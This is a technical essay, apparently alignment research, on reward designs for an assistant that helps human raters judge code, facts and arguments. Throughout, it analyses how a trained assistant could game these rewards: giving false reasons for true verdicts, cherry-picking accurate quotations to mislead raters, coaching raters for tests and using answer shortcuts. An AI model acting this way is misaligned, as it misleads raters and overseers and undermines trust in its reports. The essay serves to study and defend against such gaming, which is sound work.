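Planted errors are also probably easier to catch than real ones. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges did worse when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen than when it argued for one assigned to it, probably because models choose wrong answers mostly on harder questions, while the researchers assigned wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. A correction rate of 0.60 on planted errors may therefore overstate how often raters would catch the assistant's own mistakes.

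### Subtracting what an assertion would earn

If the worry is that "it is flawed" earns full reward, the developer might pay only for what the rest of the message adds. One group of raters sees the full message and another sees only the bare verdict, and the assistant's reward is the difference in accuracy:

reward = accuracy with the full message − accuracy with the bare assertion.

At the acceptance rates used earlier (60% for a bare assertion and 95% for the test case [5, 5, 3]), the assertion now earns 0 and the test case earns 0.35. If every rater already defers, both earn 0, and the developer learns that the evidence does not improve accuracy.

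This is a useful measurement, but it barely changes the incentive. For a given item and verdict, the accuracy of the bare assertion is the same whatever message the assistant writes, so subtracting it can't change which message scores best. At the earlier rates of 70% and 97%, "definitely flawed" scores 0.10 and the false story about negative numbers scores 0.37. The false story still scores higher than the test case.

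The assistant can gain from the subtraction itself only by lowering the number being subtracted. If the assistant writes its own bare verdict, it could make that verdict sound doubtful. If the same raters see bare verdicts over many items, the assistant could make those verdicts unreliable so that raters stop trusting them. A developer should therefore keep the wording of the bare verdict constant, use the same verdict in both versions, and use different raters for each version.

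With the subtraction, the plain justification in Cai and colleagues' test would also earn all 9.5 points it adds to accuracy at *a* = 0.95. Under balanced scoring it would earn −1 point, so a developer learns more from the comparison with an assertion when that comparison includes enough of the assistant's mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues come closest to measuring an assertion baseline. In one version of their experiment, the judge saw only the problem and the stronger model's solution. This shows what the solution achieves without an argument for it, though it isn't quite a bare assertion, because a judge can check a program by reading it.

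### Hiding the verdict and showing only evidence

The simplest repair with some direct support is to hide the assistant's verdict from raters so they can't defer to it. The support comes from Jain and colleagues' results with quotations. But unlike their fact-checker, an assistant trained on the rater-accuracy reward would learn to choose quotations for their effect on the rater.

An assistant can convey almost as much by choosing what to show as by giving a verdict. Anil and colleagues' prover could only point to a part of the image, and when the image contained no plus, it pointed to the part that looked most convincing. That did little harm, because a verifier that looks at the right spot can see whether a plus is there. A failing test case can be checked in the same way. But no single quotation can settle a question that depends on the whole body of evidence.

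Suppose a rater has to decide whether a report on ten trials shows that a drug works. If the drug works, each trial has an 80% chance of a good result, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. The rater starts out undecided, and the assistant quotes three trials, accurately, all with good results. If the assistant had picked the trials at random, the odds that the drug works would be

(0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 19 to 1,

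so the rater should be 95% sure. But if the assistant searched the report for three good results, it would find them almost always when the drug works and about 62% of the time when it doesn't. The odds are then only about 1.6 to 1, and the rater should be 62% sure. A rater who takes the quotations at face value will be far too confident, and no check on whether they are genuine would reveal the problem.

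This selection looks helpful on a task with a known answer. The assistant knows that the drug works, finds the three best trials, and leads the rater to the right verdict. Later, on a report with no recorded answer, it wrongly concludes that another drug works and finds three good trials for that one too.

Khan and colleagues' consultancy results suggest how much of this is possible with genuine quotations. Their model judges averaged 54% across right and wrong consultants, so *q*₀ + *q*₁ = 1.08. These judges accepted the right answer only 8 percentage points more often than the wrong one, even though they were told to trust only quotations that matched the story. For human judges, who averaged 78%, the difference was 56 points. The consultants also wrote arguments around their quotations, so the choice of quotations can't be the only cause of the judges' errors. An experiment that varied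 only that choice would be a better test.

Letting the rater read everything removes the problem where that is practical. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every model judge did best when it read the full text itself, rather than extracts from a consultant or two debaters. For a contract of several thousand pages, a developer could instead let a second model choose quotations for the other side. The rater in the drug example would then see some of the failed trials, if the second model knew where to look and the rater was willing to read twice as much.

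## Scoring the rater's understanding and reasoning

Opponents and balanced scoring can make raters harder to fool, but an assistant can still earn full reward by giving a false reason for a true verdict. To avoid rewarding the false reason, a developer has to score something besides the verdict, such as what the rater can do after reading the assistant's message or the reasoning in the message itself.

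### Changing the item after the verdict

Suppose a developer repairs the sorting function from the code-review example so that it removes duplicates before sorting. The right verdict changes from "flawed" to "correct". The developer then shows the repaired function to the rater who judged the original, with no new message from the assistant.

A rater who read only "it is flawed" can't tell whether the repair fixed anything, and will probably repeat "flawed". A rater who believed the story about negative numbers will probably repeat it too, because the repair has nothing to do with negative numbers. But a rater who learned the test input [5, 5, 3] can try it again and see that the function now returns 3, as the specification requires. One passing test doesn't prove that the function works, but it removes the rater's only reason for calling the function flawed.

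If the assistant earns reward for the second verdict as well as the first, the test case now earns more than the false story. The developer must also include changes that leave the verdict alone, such as renaming a variable, or raters will learn to enter the opposite of whatever they entered before. Let *f* be how often a rater changes the verdict when it should change, and *g* how often they change it when it shouldn't. The score

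*f* − *g*

is 0 for a rater who always repeats the old verdict and 0 for one who always switches. A rater who notices 80% of the repairs and reacts wrongly to 10% of the harmless edits scores 0.70.

Some changes to a sentence let the rater infer the new verdict without having seen any evidence. Suppose a sentence correctly says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the assistant says only that this is accurate. If the developer changes the year to 1936, the rater can infer that the new sentence is false. The test works better if the original sentence says 1936 and the developer changes it to 1932. A rater who knows only that 1936 is wrong can't tell whether 1932 is right, but one who has read a quotation with the date can.

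### Fresh items and new questions

A stricter test gives the rater a different item without assistance. One function might be supposed to return the second-smallest distinct value in a list but instead return the second element of the sorted list, which fails on [3, 3, 5]. Another might return the last element of the sorted list as the largest value, which is correct even if numbers repeat. A rater who learned from the assisted review to think about duplicates can judge both functions, but one who concluded that functions that sort lists are usually flawed will get the second wrong.

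This may be more than a developer needs. A rater could run [5, 5, 3] on a computer, see the wrong result and enter "flawed" without working out why the function fails. That rater has checked the assistant's claim properly and would pass the test with the repaired function, but might learn nothing that helps with a new function. Unaided skill matters if raters must notice mistakes that the assistant doesn't point out.

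The developer can also ask why the verdict holds. But if the assistant has written that the function "returns the wrong value when the largest number repeats", a rater can copy that sentence without understanding it. A better question is one the message didn't cover, such as what the function returns for [7, 7, 2] and for [5, 3, 3], and whether each result is right. It returns 7 for the first, which is wrong, and 3 for the second, which is right. A rater who thinks that any duplicate breaks the function will get the second case wrong. The developer can grade the answers by running the program.

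Asking raters whether they feel they understood would be easier, but *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found such measures unreliable. In its experiment, people trusted an AI system more when its recommendations came with explanations. A persuasive assistant would presumably do well on a questionnaire about trust or understanding.

### What an explanation teaches and what it gives away

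An explanation can help someone reach an answer by informing them or by containing the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose a way to separate these effects for models that explain their own answers. They start from *simulatability*, how well an observer can predict the model's answer.

Let *x* be the item and *e* the explanation. *A*(*x*, *e*) is 1 if an observer who sees both predicts the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. *A*(*x*) and *A*(*e*) are the same for an observer who sees only the item or only the explanation. An explanation *leaks* if *A*(*e*) = 1, meaning that the observer can name the answer without having seen the question. Then

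LAS₀ = average of *A*(*x*, *e*) − *A*(*x*) over explanations that don't leak,

LAS₁ = the same average over explanations that leak, and

LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Subtracting *A*(*x*) removes the credit for answers the observer would have predicted anyway. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the leaking explanations, which are usually the majority, from dominating the score.

Hase and colleagues used a small language model as the observer. On a set of commonsense questions, it predicted the answer 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

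They don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on a second task, since it is hard to explain an answer without revealing it. But leakage does distort people's opinions of explanations. Crowd workers' ratings were most closely associated with whether an explanation gave away the answer, and hardly at all with LAS, so rewarding the raters' approval would probably produce more leakage.

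LAS reduces the credit for giving the answer away but doesn't remove it. Suppose an observer is right 60% of the time without explanations. An assistant writes 80 bare assertions, which raise the observer's accuracy to 100% on those items, and 20 confusing hints, which lower it to 55% on the rest. LAS₁, the gain from the assertions, is 0.40, and LAS₀, the gain from the hints, is −0.05. LAS is their average, 0.175, although the assistant taught the observer nothing. If all 100 messages were bare assertions, LAS₀ would have no items to average, so the developer couldn't calculate LAS.

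LAS also measures how well an observer predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On a known-answer task with an assistant that is always right, this is the same as predicting the truth. On other tasks, an explanation that led an observer to predict the assistant's wrong answer would score well.

Hase and colleagues tried training on a related reward. With *p* for the observer's probability of naming the model's answer, it was

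*r* = α·*p*(answer | *x*, *e*) − (1 − α)·*p*(answer | *e*).

The second term penalises explanations that let the observer name the answer without seeing the item. In the more stable version of the training, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, though leakage in one case fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. The models were small and dated from 2020, so this weak result is little evidence of what training could do now.

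Applied to code review with α = ½, the formula's penalty would teach the assistant to leave out the result of its own test. "It is flawed" reveals the verdict whether or not the reader has the code, so it scores ½ − ½ = 0. "Try [5, 5, 3]" reveals nothing to a reader who can't see the code, as long as the assistant also suggests test inputs for correct functions. If a rater who has the code then reaches the right verdict 95% of the time, the message scores 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. But "try [5, 5, 3]: it returns 5 and should return 3" reveals the verdict without the code, so it scores 0, like the bare assertion. Leaving out the result makes the rater do a little more work and isn't obviously an improvement. Neither LAS nor this reward penalises the assistant for giving a false reason.

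### Assistance that aims to teach

Several experiments have tried to help people make decisions while also improving their skill. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that explanations often fail to teach because they don't address the reader's mistake. Their system gives *contrastive* explanations, which show why the AI's choice is better than the one a person would probably have made, rather than just listing the reasons for the AI's choice. It uses a separate model to predict the average person's choice, finds where that choice differs from the AI's, and has a language model explain only those differences.

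An experiment with 628 people tested how AI explanations affected their own skill at an exercise-recommendation task. One group had no AI, another had ordinary explanations, and three had contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random choice, or the choice the person had just made. Comparisons with the predicted choice improved people's independent skill significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate. The advantage over comparisons with a random choice was only marginally significant, and the experiment measured only short-term learning.

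In a contrastive review of the sorting function, the assistant might explain that the function looks right because it works whenever all the numbers are different, and then show what happens with [5, 5, 3]. To write this, the assistant has to predict where the rater will go wrong. It could use the same prediction to choose the false reason that the rater is least likely to check, so the developer still has to score what the rater learned.

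Rewarding learning directly has proved difficult. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), the system chose among four kinds of assistance for each decision, rather than writing explanations itself. The options included explanations without a recommendation, and help only on request. The researchers first recorded 142 people receiving these kinds of assistance at random. They then used the records to train some policies to maximise accuracy on the current decision and others to maximise accuracy on questions people answered after the assistance ended.

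Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on 316 people and again on 964. Policies trained for accuracy improved accuracy in both experiments. The policy trained for learning beat the accuracy policy on learning only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers attribute this to a weak training signal and the lack of any kind of assistance that reliably teaches. A model that writes its own messages would have many more than the four options these policies chose from, but its training signal would be just as weak, because a single message has little effect on how someone judges a different item later.

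They also mention explanations phrased as questions, one of several methods meant to make people think about an AI system's advice instead of just accepting it. Like a tutor's leading questions, these can hint at the verdict, so a developer would need the same tests to find out whether the rater had learned anything.

### Rewarding the right reason

The developer could instead score the rater's reason for the verdict. If each flawed item comes with a record of its error, as it does in the expert notes in *FindTheFlaws*, the assistant could earn a point only when the rater enters the right verdict and names the recorded error. The assistant would then earn nothing for the false story about negative numbers, even if the rater believed it.

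The rater might still repeat a phrase the assistant supplied, but the phrase would at least be true, which matters if a programmer will act on the comment. A bigger difficulty is that an item can have several errors, and the record may not include them all. A rater who found a real error missing from the record would get no credit, so the assistant would learn to point out the kinds of error that experts tend to write down.

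Developers often check only the verdict at the end of a critique. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to identify whether a mathematical solution was wrong and why. They gave a small model the question, a student's solution and the correct solution, and asked it for a step-by-step critique that never mentioned having seen the correct one. They kept every critique whose final "True" or "False" was right, so one that blamed the wrong step could pass as easily as a sound one.

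The critiques were still useful. The researchers used them to train a verifier, which then weighted the votes among 16 solutions to each problem. This raised accuracy from 55.7% with a plain majority vote to 58.2% for a small solver, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a larger one. A developer who needs only better votes may not care whether every reason is right. But these gains don't show that a person could rely on the critiques to find the mistake. (Yang and colleagues also found that when most training examples were wrong solutions, the verifier learned to answer "False" to everything, which is why they balanced the two kinds.)

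The developer could also score every step of an argument, which would catch a false statement in the middle of a critique that ends in the right verdict. If the developer averages the scores, an argument with one invalid step out of four gets 0.75, but the assistant can raise this to 0.95 by adding sixteen trivial steps. Using the lowest score instead removes this incentive, but the assistant then loses the whole reward if the step-checker mistakenly marks a single valid step as invalid.

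A series of true statements can also fail to form a valid argument. "The function sorts the list. It then returns the second-to-last element. Therefore it is flawed" contains two true statements and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow because neither statement concerns repeated numbers. A checker that only tests whether each sentence is true would approve all three, so it has to test whether each step follows from the previous ones, which is harder.

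### Critiques with a checkable witness

The test case [5, 5, 3] needs no such judgement, since anyone can run it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) calls this kind of evidence a *witness*. A witness shows that an answer is wrong, and someone can verify it from a short excerpt without understanding the whole. The paper's examples include a failing test, a counterexample to a step in a proof, an algebra slip and an internal contradiction.

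In their system, a critic has to attach a witness to one of three claims:

- An *incorrectness* claim says that the answer contains a specific error.
- An *ill-posedness* claim says that the question is defective. If the specification asked for the "second-largest value" and left out "distinct", [5, 5, 3] would show that it has two readings, since the answer could be 5 or 3.
- An *obscurity* claim says that the answer leaves out something a reader would need in order to check it. A bare assertion is an obvious target.

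A verifier with a limited budget upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. Marro and colleagues require the verifier to be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a witness that the verifier upholds.

They used this to rank eight models on mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions, answered each other's, and criticised the answers. Other models voted on each criticism, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases where the votes weren't unanimous. Replacing these human judges with a single model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, hardly changed the rankings (rank correlations of at least 0.98). This suggests that judging one narrow claim is much easier than answering the question. But rankings can stay similar even when many individual judgements are wrong, and the human judges were allowed to use language models,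 so their judgements weren't fully independent of AI.

Marro and colleagues built a benchmark and didn't train anything on these outcomes. As a reward, though, a witness would do what the verdict can't. A developer might pay the assistant 1 for a witness that the verifier upholds, deduct *c* for one it rejects, and pay nothing for silence. The claim about negative numbers would then lose *c* as soon as someone ran it, even though the function really is flawed. If an invented witness has a probability *u* of getting past the verifier, inventing it pays only when

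*u* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1, an invention has to succeed more than half the time, and with *c* = 4, more than 80% of the time. The same threshold applies to honest critics, so a large deduction would also keep them from reporting errors they weren't sure they could demonstrate.

### Separating strength from correctness

Many arguments have no witness that a computer or a novice can check. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) deal with questions that have no accessible answer, such as whether a moral theory is right. They claim that people can agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. In their dataset, experts rated 951 critiques of short texts from 0 to 1 on several scales.

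*Strength* is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. *Centrality* is how much those claims matter to the text. *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true. A critique made up of true statements that refute nothing is completely correct but has no strength, and a strong critique can be partly false. For example, if the code fails on [5, 5, 3] but handles negative numbers correctly, the critique "It fails on [5, 5, 3], and it also fails on negative numbers" would get full strength for the test case and perhaps 0.5 for correctness. Under the rubric, a false addition like this normally doesn't lower the strength score, so a developer who rewarded strength alone would normally not penalize the assistant for adding false claims.

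One of their examples is a bad argument for a true conclusion. A short text supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise does, because saying that all of someone's moral beliefs are true is a moral claim.

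Both critiques conclude that the text fails, and the experts agreed. But the first critique's reasoning is weak, because reporting that someone holds a moral belief only states a fact about that person. Three experts therefore gave it strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1, while all three gave the second critique a strength of 1. A reward based only on the verdict would have scored the two critiques equally. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a strength of 0.9 and called it "excellent", which shows why a developer can't simply leave the scoring of critiques to a model.

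The rubric gives appeals to authority no credit for strength unless the critique also argues the point. The remark that every experienced reviewer sees the flaw would therefore score 0 on its own.

Several experts independently rated 52 critiques to see how far they agreed, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing them. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion agreed closely about the critique's strength. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how intuitive an example was. The experts had instructions to change a rating only because of a specific argument, but ordinary social influence may still explain some of the final agreement.

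### Right answers by shortcuts

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much "solution hacking" goes undetected when only the final answer counts. In solution hacking, a model gets the right answer by guessing, searching or enumerating where the problem calls for a derivation. The paper studies benchmark scores, not training rewards, but both treat every right answer alike.

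They collected 3,528 solutions to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from eleven models, and used a panel of three models to identify shortcuts. The share of correct answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to a set of very hard questions. If assistants behave the same way, they would use shortcuts most on hard problems, where raters most need help.

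The researchers also told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost score had come from shortcuts. The models mostly declined to answer instead of replacing the shortcuts with derivations, and they declined on 22.5% of the problems.

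A shortcut isn't always bad for a rater, however. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size, tested the odd numbers nearby and found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But a rater with a computer could multiply the six numbers together and confirm that they are prime and consecutive. No other primes have the same product, so this is excellent evidence for an assistant to give, and penalising it just because a textbook would have used another method would be a mistake. A shortcut is harmful when a wrong answer would have passed the same check, as when a model guesses a chemical compound and confirms that it fits one of several clues.

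### Coaching and recitation

An assistant trained on any of these scores will look for the easiest way to raise it, as it did with the verdict.

| What earns reward | What does the grading | How the assistant could earn it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on a changed item | Recorded answers | Hints about the edits developers usually make |
| An unaided verdict on a fresh item | Recorded answers | Rules of thumb that hold only for the training items |
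| Questions about new inputs | The program's output | Practice on the likely questions |
| Prediction minus leakage | An observer model | False reasons that don't state the verdict |
| Naming the recorded error | An expert's note and a judge | A phrase for the rater to repeat |
| Valid steps | A judge of steps | True but irrelevant steps |
| An upheld witness | A local check | Trivial complaints |
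| Strength and correctness | Experts, or a model trained on their ratings | Arguments that suit the graders' tastes |

Suppose every repaired function in the training set uses a command that removes duplicates. The assistant could tell raters that any function with this command is fine. They would pass the test, which uses changed items, but would also approve a function that uses the command in the wrong place. The developer can respond by adding the command to some functions without fixing them, and by choosing each edit only after the assistant has written its message. If raters can then judge many unexpected changes to an item, it hardly matters that the assistant was coaching them for a test, because coaching for a test this varied is close to teaching.

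Recitation is mainly a problem for tests that ask raters to state a reason. If a test instead asks what happens with [5, 3, 3], a rater who has memorised "it fails when the largest number repeats" still has to work out the answer. Questions like this are harder to write outside programming and mathematics. For the bridge, the developer might ask which part of the quotation settles the date, but the assistant could easily have pointed that out too.

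With witnesses, a developer has to worry less about what the rater understands and more about what the witness shows. An assistant could point out a real but unimportant inconsistency in a contract and let the rater conclude that the whole contract is defective. Cooper and colleagues' centrality scale addresses this problem by giving a low score to a successful attack on an unimportant claim. Marro and colleagues treat an excessive number of claims as grounds for rejecting a critique, though none of their critics tried making too many. Neither group has tested its rules on a model trained against them.

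### Costs and graders

A second judgement on every item would roughly double the cost of rating, but the developer can test a random sample. Suppose raters accept the true test case 95% of the time and the false story 97% of the time, as in the earlier example, so the story earns 0.02 more on the original function. After a repair, suppose raters who know the test case change their verdict 80% of the time and raters who believe the story never do. If half of the changed items are repairs, and both groups do equally well on the rest, the test case earns 0.40 more per changed item. Testing a share π of items then removes the story's advantage when

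0.40·π > 0.02,

or π > 5%. On average, one test for every twenty items would be enough, provided the assistant can't predict which items the developer will test. Random variation in the raters' answers would call for more.

Fresh items require many more judgements because the effect is much smaller. If a new kind of explanation raised unaided accuracy from 60% to 62%, a developer would need about 9,300 judgements in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is practical for comparing two finished assistants but not for scoring individual messages, so it makes sense to use fresh items for occasional evaluation and changed items for training.

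Expert judgement is also slow. Cooper and colleagues' ratings took 5 to 15 minutes each for short texts. The human decisions in Marro and colleagues' benchmark averaged a little over two minutes per answer (about 90 hours for 2,464 answers) because people saw only the disputed claims, not the full answers.

Whoever grades the reasons also has to be trustworthy, or the assistant will learn to persuade the grader instead of the rater. Changed and fresh items avoid this problem because the recorded answer decides whether the rater was right. The problem remains for free-form reasons, which need a grader. Measured against experts' judgments, Ren and colleagues' panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

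Even a grader this poor gives the model some incentive to avoid shortcuts. If the developer deducts λ for every flagged answer, a shortcut loses 0.61λ on average and a sound solution 0.17λ, so the model gains from a shortcut only when it raises the chance of reward by more than 0.44λ. With λ = 1, the shortcut would have to add 44 percentage points, which is unlikely on easy problems but quite possible on problems the model can't otherwise solve. The share of shortcuts flagged would also fall below 61% during training, as the model learned which ones the panel overlooks. The best remedy is to give the grader an easier job than the rater has. On known-answer tasks, the grader can see the expert's description of the error and only has to compare the rater's explanation with it, and experts can regularly regrade a sample that the assistant can't identify.

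### Problems no rater can understand

All the tests of understanding assume that the rater could understand the reason if someone explained it well. Some true verdicts will have reasons that no available rater can follow. If the assistant earns reward only for reasons the rater understands, it will favor reporting flaws that are easy to explain. If a program has a misspelt error message and a subtle weakness in its encryption, the assistant would do best to report the misspelling.

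Witnesses somewhat extend the range of claims a rater can check. A rater can see that clause 12 of a contract contradicts clause 340 without understanding all of its several thousand pages. Marro and colleagues make the same point about a 50-page proof, where checking one disputed step may be easy even if checking the whole proof isn't. But a witness can only show that something is wrong. An assistant that truthfully says "correct" has no witness to offer, so the rater has to rely on the critics' failure to find a flaw.

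How much this failure means depends on how often the critics catch flawed items. Suppose half of the items are flawed. If critics produce a valid witness for 90% of the flawed items and never for the others, an item that survives has a 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or 91%, chance of being correct. If they produce one for only half of the flawed items, the chance falls to 67%. The developer can measure the critics' success rate on tasks with known answers but not on the hardest problems, where it is probably lower.

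Some subjects have no witnesses. Marro and colleagues mention subjective judgements, and claims that something exists when nobody can produce it. They also accept that people may one day be unable to check even narrow claims, and say this would require a fundamentally different approach. Until then, a developer can copy their practice of leaving some claims unresolved. A rater who can't follow the assistant's reason could enter "unable to check" instead of "flawed", and the assistant would neither gain nor lose reward for that item. The developer could still use the assistant's verdict, but would have to record it as the assistant's rather than as a human check.
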